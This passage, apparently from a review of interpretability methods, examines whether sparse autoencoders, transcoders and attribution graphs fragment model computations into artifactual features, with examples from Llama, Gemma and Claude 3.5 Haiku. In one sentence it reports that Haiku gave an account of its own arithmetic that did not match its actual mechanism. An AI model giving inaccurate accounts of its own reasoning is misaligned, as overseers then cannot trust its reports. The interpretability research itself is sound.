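Real SAEs may not tile manifolds this way, because tiling depends on the manifold's shape. All the points on the toy circle lie at the same distance from the centre, but the strength of a representation in a language model usually varies. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, tiling stopped. The SAEs gained almost nothing from having more than about two features per dimension, which is the number the axis solution needs.

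A likely reason is that the encoders they used, ReLU and JumpReLU, switch a feature on when the input lies far enough along some direction. In two dimensions, the feature is on for everything on one side of a straight line. That line cuts an arc from a thin circle. On a thick ring, it cuts off a wide range of angles at large distances from the center and none at small ones, so a feature can no longer represent one narrow range of angles. A TopK encoder keeps the k strongest features, however strong they are, and might behave differently.

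Michaud and colleagues leave the question open for real models, since nobody knows α or β. They estimate β at about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They base one estimate of α, from 0.5 to 0.7, on how quickly firing frequency falls from the most common Gemma Scope features to the rarest. This estimate looks mistaken, because the measured exponents are −0.57 and −0.74 and in their model the exponent equals −(1+α). That would make α negative and put the SAEs on the harmless side of the threshold. The researchers also warn that splitting, absorption and tiling could all distort these frequencies.

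They also looked for direct signs of tiling. If thousands of features crowd onto one small surface, neighbouring features should point in nearly the same direction, but few did in Gemma Scope. In one large SAE, at most about a hundred features had a very close neighbour, and all of those neighbours had stopped firing. This is evidence against massive crowding, but the test would miss coarser tiling. For example, eight features spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with their neighbours, which would not stand out.

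### Curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Tiling can only be an artifact if the model contains a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curves in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that differ mainly in one quantity. The activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for temperatures and ages formed lines, and those for years formed a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

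They also tested whether the model uses these shapes. Starting from a sentence about temperature, they moved the activation step by step along the curve and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot". The probabilities shifted smoothly and in the expected order. The model's later layers therefore respond to position on the curve, including positions between the examples.

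Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curve:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of features spans the space that contains the whole curve, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
- Shattering: each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and features for different stretches are almost never active together.
- Dilution: several overlapping features are active at each point, the active set changes along the curve, and no small group accounts for the whole.

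The features that act as axes for the circle are close to an example of capture, and the features that tile it are an example of shattering. Dilution is the least tidy of the three cases because many features encode the same stretch of the representation in parallel.

They built artificial data with a known answer to see when each occurs. The data contained 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, embedded in a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of points from four of them. They trained SAEs with 512 features on this data and varied the number allowed to be active from 3 to 25. Very small numbers produced shattering and large ones produced dilution. Capture worked best in between, though the best number depended on the measure. Reconstruction from a small group of features peaked at about four active features, while the pattern of which features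 fired together was clearest at about 8 to 16.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each curve, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the chosen features together reconstructed the curve. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more features than dimensions the curve occupies, so they place current SAEs in the dilution regime.

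Part of that excess is unavoidable because a feature's strength cannot be negative. Even the compact solution for the circle above uses four features for two dimensions. But Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted groups as often ten times larger than the number of dimensions, which this constraint cannot explain. Their result also makes the thick-ring experiment less reassuring, because these SAEs produced localised features from a real model's activations.

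In most of the SAEs, some features for years responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. These are much like the last-digit and range rules of the 541-rule adding machine. Here they describe a helix, on which a year's position within the coil and its position along the coil are two coordinates of a single point. An SAE can therefore produce a list of such rules from one smooth representation.

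Comparing different SAEs supports the same reading. The directions of individual features matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the SAEs agreed closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared only the activations along a particular curve. The SAEs therefore captured the same curve but divided it into different features.

### Putting the pieces back together

If the fragments jointly preserve the curve, it may be possible to find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues try to do this from the pattern of which features are active at the same time. They record each feature a as on (sₐ = 1) or off (sₐ = −1) and fit a formula from physics known as the Ising model, which gives the probability of each overall pattern s:

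p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jₐᵦ sₐ sᵦ + Σ hₐ sₐ)

The h terms account for how often each feature fires. Each J describes the direct link between two features after accounting for the others, and is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured curves should give mostly positive links, shattered curves mostly negative ones, and diluted curves a mixture. Strong links of either sign mark out clear groups for captured and shattered curves, but links alone don't do so for diluted curves, the kind Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. They therefore also check whether the activity within each candidate group varies along only a few dimensions.

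These links separated features for colours, days and temperatures into their groups much better than the similarity of the features' directions did, though the test used only three features per group. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of recovery unreliable because many features respond to several things at once, and they recommend it only until better tools exist.

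The method is also limited because it can show that features cover the same quantity, but not that the model handles that quantity with one mechanism. If a network learned a hundred separate detectors for a hundred ranges of numbers, no two would fire on the same number. Their links would therefore be strongly negative, and the method would group them just as it groups features that each represent part of a single curve.

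### Drawing a giraffe

A thought experiment from a debate among interpretability researchers extends the argument from representation to computation. It involves a hypothetical network that draws whatever animal a person asks for. The first thirty layers process the request "draw me a giraffe" and reduce it to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The remaining layers use only those numbers to draw the shapes and contain nothing specific to giraffes.

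A researcher now trains an SAE on the later layers, using requests for thousands of different animals. Describing a giraffe with the fifty numbers would take up to fifty active features, while a giraffe feature takes one. The SAE is therefore likely to contain features for giraffes, elephants and so on, and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". The drawing procedure is still general, because someone who set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn would get a drawing of a unicorn, even if the network had never encountered one. A researcher who concluded from the features that the network stores a list of animals would be mistaken, since the list comes from the SAE's training data and penalty.

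The main objection is that a language model does far more than one task. A dictionary for the drawing network has room for a thousand animals. In a dictionary that must also cover Latin grammar, programming and newspaper opinion, a thousand animal features would displace many others, and fifty shape features that fire together might be a better use of the space. Michaud and colleagues express the same trade-off with α and β. It makes the giraffe problem more likely for common tasks than for rare ones, and in large dictionaries than in small ones. Numbers, dates and positions in a text are common, so the problem should be worst for them.

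### What a fragmented dictionary leaves open

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a fragmented description may still be true. A feature that fires on Wednesdays corresponds to a region of the model's circle of days, and the features together preserve the circle. In Olah's terms, such a description is needlessly complicated but not unfaithful. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although similar features in different models suggested to them that features are more than an accident of one network.

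The reply works well for tiling and most splitting, but less well for absorption, where a feature's natural label, "starts with S", is wrong for some words.

Tiles can also arise without an SAE, as they do in the brain. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and the animal's location can be read from the whole population of cells. Individual neurons in a language model might divide up a range of numbers in the same way, and the Llama 3 8B neuron for results between 150 and 180 may be an example.

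The larger gap in the argument is that SAEs trained on activations describe what a network represents but not how it computes. Suppose two networks each store the hour of the day as a point on a circle and must compute the time five hours later. One could use a layer that rotates the whole circle by 75 degrees, which takes four numbers to specify. The other could use 24 detectors, each of which responds to one hour and outputs the answer for it. If the activations before and after the layer are the same in both networks, SAEs trained on those activations will also be the same. Each network will appear to have 24 features going in, 24 coming out and a simple rule connecting each pair.

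An SAE describes only the activations, so it cannot distinguish the two networks. A long list of narrow SAE features is therefore poor evidence that a model computes with narrow rules. Showing that the features tile a circle is also poor evidence that the model rotates the circle. A transcoder models the step from input to output, but it also has a sparsity penalty.

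## The view that transcoders turn a computation into a lookup table

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer, so it can predict the layer's output accurately, using features that are easy to label, and still be mechanistically unfaithful, computing that output differently from the layer. An SAE can't mislead in this way, because the model's own layers still do the computation.

Researchers had a practical reason to accept this risk. The effect of one SAE feature on another in a later layer runs through thousands of neurons and changes with the input. Transcoder features connect through fixed weights, so Dunefsky and colleagues could split each connection into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. Olah writes that he underestimated at the time how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was.

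The transcoder's harder target can also help. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a transcoder and an SAE on a network with known features. The transcoder's output directions matched the true ones better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47 for the SAE.

Researchers who build transcoders have made some of the strongest criticisms of them. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into very small pieces. In their example, each of a transcoder's addition features holds a single fact, such as that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. They call this description accurate in some sense but inefficient, and say it misses structure in the model. Whether it does depends on how the model adds, which is disputed. Small networks avoid this problem when the procedure they use is already known.

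### Memorising one input

The network in Olah's note computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If xᵢ is −0.4, the left-hand neuron gives 0 and the right-hand one gives 0.4. Each number in the training inputs is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network, with a sparsity penalty, learns the same two features for each number.

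Olah then made one input recur. The point p has a 1 in each of its first three places and 0 everywhere else, and in one experiment it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(s(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and s and b determine how close the input must be to p before the feature responds. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It responds to p and outputs p, which is correct. But the network has no component for p, and processes each of the three numbers separately, as it does for any other input.

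Suppose s is 2 and b is 5. On p the sum is 3, so the feature's strength is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and it outputs exactly p. It stays off unless the three numbers add up to more than 2.5. The ordinary features for those three places now have to stay off on p, or the output would be too large. In Olah's transcoder, they had rotated so that they were off on p. For example, a feature that reads x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ instead of x₁ is zero on p, but still equals x₁ whenever the other two numbers are zero.

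The datapoint feature survives training because it lets the model use one active feature on p instead of the three that the ordinary solution needs. If p makes up a fraction r of the data and each active feature adds λ to the loss, this lowers the average sparsity penalty by 2λr per input. This reduction has to exceed the error that the rotated features add on other inputs. The estimate fits what Olah found when he varied r and λ. Datapoint features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and the product λr determines whether they form.

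Language-model transcoders easily meet both conditions. Web text repeats licences, famous quotations and small sums many times, and the transcoder's training objective rewards sparsity. But the language model probably memorises some of that text too, and a datapoint feature would then describe the model correctly. We can't tell from the feature alone whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

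Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all its claims. The example shows that a transcoder can memorise something the original network did not, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Matching the response to small changes

The datapoint feature gives the right output on p, but changing p slightly shows how it differs from the real network. If the second number in p rises from 1 to 1.1, the real network raises only its second output, by 0.1. The datapoint feature, with s equal to 2, raises the first three outputs by 0.2 each.

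A layer's Jacobian is the table of all such responses. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the absolute-value network, every entry off the diagonal is zero, because each output depends only on the input in the same place. The datapoint feature fills in a block of three rows and three columns. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

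‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing the full penalty would take a lot of compute for a large layer. Comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small step in a random direction v is enough, provided the comparison is repeated with new directions throughout training. The squared difference between the two responses, J_MLP v and J_TC v, is on average proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, this method removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three places stayed slightly rotated.

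Olah doesn't claim this is the ideal solution. Training can lower the new penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian a lot and add little to the sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features makes such features less advantageous.

Superposition causes a deeper problem. Suppose a real model spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. When those neurons are active, the layer responds strongly to changes in that concept and weakly to changes in about nine other directions. The weak responses are side effects of sharing neurons, but a transcoder would have to reproduce them to match the Jacobian exactly.

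The Jacobian is still useful as a measurement. Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP layers they replace in the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing*. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Ameisen and colleagues saw slight signs of the same trend when they perturbed features in CLTs of different sizes. This is unwelcome because researchers usually prefer larger dictionaries for their smaller reconstruction error.

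Part of the mismatch comes from the transcoder's design, because each feature reads only one direction. A transcoder with 50 active features can therefore respond to small changes in at most 50 directions, while an MLP layer with thousands of neurons can respond to many more. Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing features with components that each transform many directions at once. These components matched the original Jacobian better.

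### Rebuilding a two-step circuit in one step

A cross-layer transcoder can also go wrong because its early features can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, demonstrates this problem on a network with hand-set weights.

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is either 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

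e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This neuron outputs 1 only if the two values in each pair differ, which happens for four of the 16 possible inputs. The inputs, intermediate values and result each have their own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

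The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, but it replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. It used eight live features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and directly set the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four detects that one XOR is false and cancels the matching intermediate values.

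A per-layer transcoder, which can write only to the layer it reads from, was just as accurate and kept the second step. Its layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h, and activated only when the answer was true, like the real neuron.

If an intervention stops the values of e, f, g and h from reaching layer 1, the real network can't output "true" for any input. In the CLT, the final answer doesn't depend on those values, so the CLT wrongly predicts that the intervention won't change the answer.

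Testing outputs on new inputs might not be enough. An idealised version of the shortcut adds up ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3) over the four combinations of signs. It agrees with the real network on all 16 inputs and on every other input with values between −1 and 1, but can differ outside that range. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness should mean anything more than correct predictions on new inputs.

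### Why the shortcut costs so little

The CLT's sparsity penalty makes writing to extra layers cheap. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues multiply its strength by the length of its decoder, the vector that it writes. If a feature writes to several layers, they join its decoders end to end and use the length of the combined vector. For N decoders of length w, that is

√(w² + w² + … + w²) = w√N

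If N layers each had a separate feature with one decoder of length w, the total decoder length would be Nw. At equal strength, one feature that writes to nine layers therefore counts three times as much as a feature that writes to one layer, while nine separate features count nine times as much.

The actual penalty favours the shared feature even more, because it applies tanh, which levels off at 1, to each feature's value. In the table, a feature with one decoder is assumed to have a value of 1 before tanh is applied.

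| Layers written to | One shared feature, before tanh | Separate features, before tanh | One shared feature, after tanh | Separate features, after tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 6.85 |

In a TopK CLT, which limits only the number of active features, extra decoders cost nothing at all.

The researchers' preferred remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoders instead of joining them, so that N decoders count as Nw, but they had not tested it. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, an open model family from Alibaba, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. The table suggests that if the sum still passes through tanh, a strong feature's penalty is already close to its maximum, so extra decoders add almost nothing to it.

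There is also pressure against using a lookup table, because its size grows quickly with the number of pairs. To check that k pairs all differ, a two-step network of this kind needs 2k + 1 neurons, whereas a table needs an entry for each of the 2ᵏ inputs that make the answer true. For the two pairs in the experiment, that is five neurons against four entries, so the table is no larger than the real circuit. For ten pairs, it is 21 neurons against 1,024 entries.

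The researchers acknowledge that 16 inputs may be unrepresentative, and that a larger set could force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. But a CLT with millions of features can reduce its training loss without covering every possible input. It could use shortcuts for common inputs, and either handle rare ones with more general features or reconstruct them inaccurately.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

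If this explanation is right, CLTs for language models should compute too much in early layers. To check, the researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly on the same text, had similar numbers of active features across layers, so the imbalance seems to come from cross-layer writing and not from GPT-2's activations.

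They also examined attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Google's Gemma 2 2B model and added up each layer's contribution to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the running total rose steadily with depth, but with a CLT, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1. This comparison is less controlled than the GPT-2 one because the two sets of transcoders came from different public releases.

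CLTs are meant to shorten the graph, so neither result proves that they are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT merges into features in layer 1. If successive layers only amplify the same signal, merging their features loses little.

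In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. None of this appears in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this interaction also happens in the model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

Researchers can test whether later layers amplify a signal or compute something new from it by blocking what an early layer passes on to them. If the later layers only amplify, the behaviour should survive. A high count of active features in layer 0 is expected in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

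### Two accounts of one licence

The choice of tool changes the conclusion in the case of the MIT licence, a short legal text included with a lot of software. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", and the researchers wanted to know whether it had simply memorised the sentence.

Per-layer transcoders revealed two groups of late features. One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. Earlier features detect the phrase "and/or" and the software-licence context. Some direct connections from the licence's own words may reflect memorisation. On this account, Gemma uses general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text.

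The CLT also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which identify individual tokens or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the features for present-tense verbs. If the CLT's account is right, Gemma has memorised the licence and looks up the next word.

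Of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, 11 activated the verb features where expected, and none of 20 control prompts did. Suppressing the features while Gemma processed the licence changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a made-up licence, the same intervention shifted predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

These interventions support the per-layer account because they acted on Gemma itself and worked on text it could not have memorised. Gemma evidently has a direction that influences verb form in general, and the CLT graph omits it. However, changing a direction can affect a model's output even if the model doesn't use that direction to reproduce a familiar sentence.

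The researchers accept that the CLT's account might be right. Gemma could recall the licence through a shallow lookup, and the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The researchers had no known circuit to check against and did not examine attention layers. The licence is also the kind of repeated text that training encourages both the model and the transcoder to memorise. Running two tools exposed the disagreement, but further checks are needed to determine which one is wrong.

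### Features that copy neurons

Even per-layer transcoders need not produce fragments that belong to the model. The close copies of single neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found among transcoder features help to show where the fragments come from. They count a feature as a copy, or neuron feature, if the direction it reads and the direction it writes both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. In Google's Gemma 3 models, two-thirds of the way through the layers, such features make up a minority of the dictionary but most of its activity:

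| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are much rarer in early layers. They also split the neurons' activity somewhat further, since in one layer of the 4B model they fired about a third as often as the neurons they matched.

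In the same layer, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05. So most of the transcoder's partial match to the layer's response to small changes came from copying neurons.

The directions of many of the other features seem to depend partly on the random directions they started from. In TopK transcoders, features that did not match neurons stayed fairly close to their starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while features that matched neurons moved almost completely away from theirs. This result depends on the transcoder's design, because in a JumpReLU transcoder most live features moved far from their starting directions whether or not they matched neurons.

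When a dictionary of a million features was retrained from a different random start, only about 22,000 features had a close match, and roughly half of those were neuron features. A researcher who counted all million as parts of the model would mostly be counting directions that another run would not reproduce.

Olah's datapoint features are a different kind of artifact. They have a systematic cause, so they should reappear whenever someone trains on the same repeated data, and stability between runs would not rule them out. Features for common phrases may be an example. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. The transcoder could have created these features because the phrases recur. But earlier research found that models represent some word pairs with small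 groups of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents the phrases they tested.

Some features that do not match a neuron may also matter. For Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 transcoder features that write to a part of the residual stream used in addition. Removing all of them cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the remaining 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, but removing both groups lowered accuracy much more than the separate results would suggest, so the 24 may act as a backup for the others.

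In two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), features that write more to later layers tend to resemble individual neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections do not follow the model's own computation. The correlation is strong but ambiguous, because a feature that correctly merged a signal amplified over several layers would also not match any single neuron.

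The transcoder features that copy single neurons matter most to the dispute over heuristics, because the transcoder did not create the fragmentation they show. In Gemma 3 4B, eight transcoder features each respond most at a particular distance from the start of a line of text, and each of seven follows the activity of a single neuron. The model's neurons already divide the line into overlapping stretches, so an analyst who looked at the neurons directly would still find a list of narrow detectors.

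## The view that tracing one input at a time hides what inputs share

Even if a dictionary divided a model's computation correctly, researchers could mistake one algorithm for many rules by studying one prompt at a time. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. When the graphs for two prompts contain different features, the model may have used two mechanisms, or it may have used different parts of the same one. Building the graphs discards much of the information needed to distinguish these cases.

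### How a prompt becomes a graph

Ameisen and colleagues give their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". To trace how it does this, they follow five steps:

1. They substitute a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP layers. On a set of moderately difficult prompts, this substitute agrees with the model's top prediction only half the time, so they add the leftover errors for the prompt back in as constants.
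2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head copies from each earlier token. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream. Each feature's input is now a weighted sum of earlier activations.
3. They compute how much each active feature, token and leftover error contributes to each later feature and to the output. A contribution is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of the connection.
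4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. They estimate each node's influence on the output along every path and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total.
5. They group the remaining features by hand. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, for example, but only its initial D matters here, so they treat the three as one.

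The transcoder has the same weights for every prompt. Information about other prompts starts to disappear when the researchers freeze attention, which can remove the part that prompts share. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by a general rule, which is to find the earlier copy of the current word and repeat what followed it. Attention heads do this search, so Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows "Sally" features promoting "Sally", but not how the model found the name. A similar text about Uncle Bob would presumably give a graph in which "Bob" promotes "Bob", and neither graph would show the rule behind both answers.

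Leaving out inactive features causes a similar problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku and found a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weak or off, and Haiku answers "Basketball". If it is about the made-up Michael Batkin, they stay on and Haiku apologises. The same mechanism explains both responses, but the researchers had to compare the two prompts to find it, because a graph normally omits inactive features.

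### One rule, two explanations

Ameisen and colleagues compare their single-prompt model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. A small invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose a layer receives a positive number z and approximates its square:

f(z) = ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(z − 1) + 2·ReLU(z − 2) + 2·ReLU(z − 3) + …

Each unit switches on when z passes a particular whole number, called its knot. The output is exactly z² at whole numbers and follows a straight line between them.

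| | z = 2.5 | z = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | 3 | 8 |
| Contributions, from knot 0 upwards | 2.5, 3, 1 | 7.5, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| Output | 6.5 | 56.5 |
| Slope | 5 | 15 |
| Formula that holds nearby | 5z − 6 | 15z − 56 |

Tracing only these two inputs would give two formulas with different numbers of active units, and even the three units active in both contribute different amounts. But the output weights all follow one rule. The unit at knot 0 has a weight of 1, and every other unit has a weight of 2. Dividing each unit's contribution by its activation reveals this rule. The unit at knot 1, for example, contributes 3 with an activation of 1.5 and 13 with an activation of 6.5, so its weight is 2 both times.

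The two explanations would look just as different if the weights followed no rule, as they might in a layer trained to output an arbitrary number for each whole-number input. The difference between them is therefore not evidence for either separate mechanisms or a single general algorithm. Even the squaring layer is only a partial example of a general algorithm, because it never multiplies z by itself and, with a finite number of units, its output is wrong beyond the last knot.

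### Two routes to 95

The best-known graph of this kind is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku. To label the features, the researchers plotted how active each one was at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two main routes to the answer:

- The approximate-magnitude path starts from features for numbers near 36 and near 59. These feed a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
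- The last-digit path starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. These feed a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together the two paths favour 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

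With attention frozen, changing one feature will almost always change the features directly connected to it as the graph predicts, so some agreement between the graph and such experiments is nearly guaranteed. Effects further along the path, and on the answer, are better evidence. The answer's change from 95 to 98 is one of these effects, and it is evidence that Haiku handles the last digit separately from the magnitude.

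The narrowness of the lookup features is harder to interpret. A feature's input is the sum of what it receives from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So neither a feature nor a neuron can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and Ameisen and colleagues see the lookup features as the necessary intermediate step.

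The intermediate step doesn't have to be a lookup table, though. If s is the sum of two whole numbers, the expression

ReLU(s − 4) − 2·ReLU(s − 5) + ReLU(s − 6)

equals 1 when s is 5 and 0 otherwise, although each of its three units responds to a wide range of sums. A network that detected every sum in this way would have many units active at once, which a transcoder's sparsity penalty discourages. The transcoder might therefore show lookup features even if the model used broad thresholds.

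### Whether reuse counts as generality

The lookup feature for final digits 6 and 9 also fires in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a table of steadily rising costs and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

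Haiku can also use such a result as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9", but they also feed features that use the 9 to reach 27.

Lindsey and colleagues call this reuse a generalizable abstraction. It is strong evidence that Haiku did not learn addition separately for each kind of text. But a general algorithm has to work across different numbers, and the feature for 6 and 9 does nothing for 3 and 4. Using the same lookup table in many kinds of text does not make it a general algorithm.

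The carrying procedure also contains a table of digit sums, so finding one in Haiku does not show that Haiku lacks a general algorithm. Haiku's graph has an approximate magnitude where the carrying procedure has a carry. This makes it look more like the adding machine with 541 rules, and the same doubt remains about whether one mechanism or many detectors produce that magnitude.

Haiku may also reuse more than the graphs show. Lindsey and colleagues describe the generalization they can identify as a lower bound, because two different features may belong to the same mechanism. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features in larger transcoders were less general. The transcoder may have split one mechanism into several features, which could lead someone comparing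 the twelve graphs to conclude that Haiku has several ways of choosing the word.

### Cut-offs that exaggerate differences

Pruning can make similar graphs look different. Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary and were chosen by hand. For one acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, keeping 80% left 55, and keeping 70% left 27.

The squaring layer shows how tracing one input can miss a shared part. Suppose an analyst keeps the fewest units that supply at least 80% of the output. This leaves only the units at knots 0 and 1 when z = 2.5, and those at knots 0 to 4 when z = 7.5. The unit at knot 2 has the same weight in both cases, but it is missing from the explanation at z = 2.5 and makes the second-largest contribution at z = 7.5.

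Selecting a fixed number of top components has a similar effect. A feature that ranks tenth on one prompt and eleventh on another will appear in only one of the two top-ten lists, even if its contribution has barely changed. The circuit-finding method of Dunefsky and colleagues works backwards and keeps only the most important features at each step. If a feature ranks just below the cutoff, the whole path leading to it can also be left out of the graph.

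Methods that use gradients add another difference between inputs. A common method multiplies an earlier feature's activation by the slope of the later feature with respect to it. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that both factors depend on the prompt if an ordinary MLP layer lies between the two features. In the squaring example, this method attributes 12.5 to the input at z = 2.5 and 112.5 at z = 7.5, about twice the actual output each time, because it treats each local slope as if it held all the way down to zero.

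### Connections that hold for every prompt

The most direct remedy is to study the connections between features without reference to a prompt. Transcoders make this possible. For two features at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues write the direct contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t as

zₛ(x) · (dₛ · eₜ)

Here zₛ(x) is the earlier feature's activation on input x, dₛ is the direction it writes and eₜ is the direction the later feature reads. The product in the right-hand brackets is the same for every input and corresponds to the weight of 2 in the squaring example.

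Dunefsky and colleagues use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of tracing one input. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates a later feature. It doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Examining the fixed weights can help answer both questions, because they include connections from features that were inactive on that prompt.

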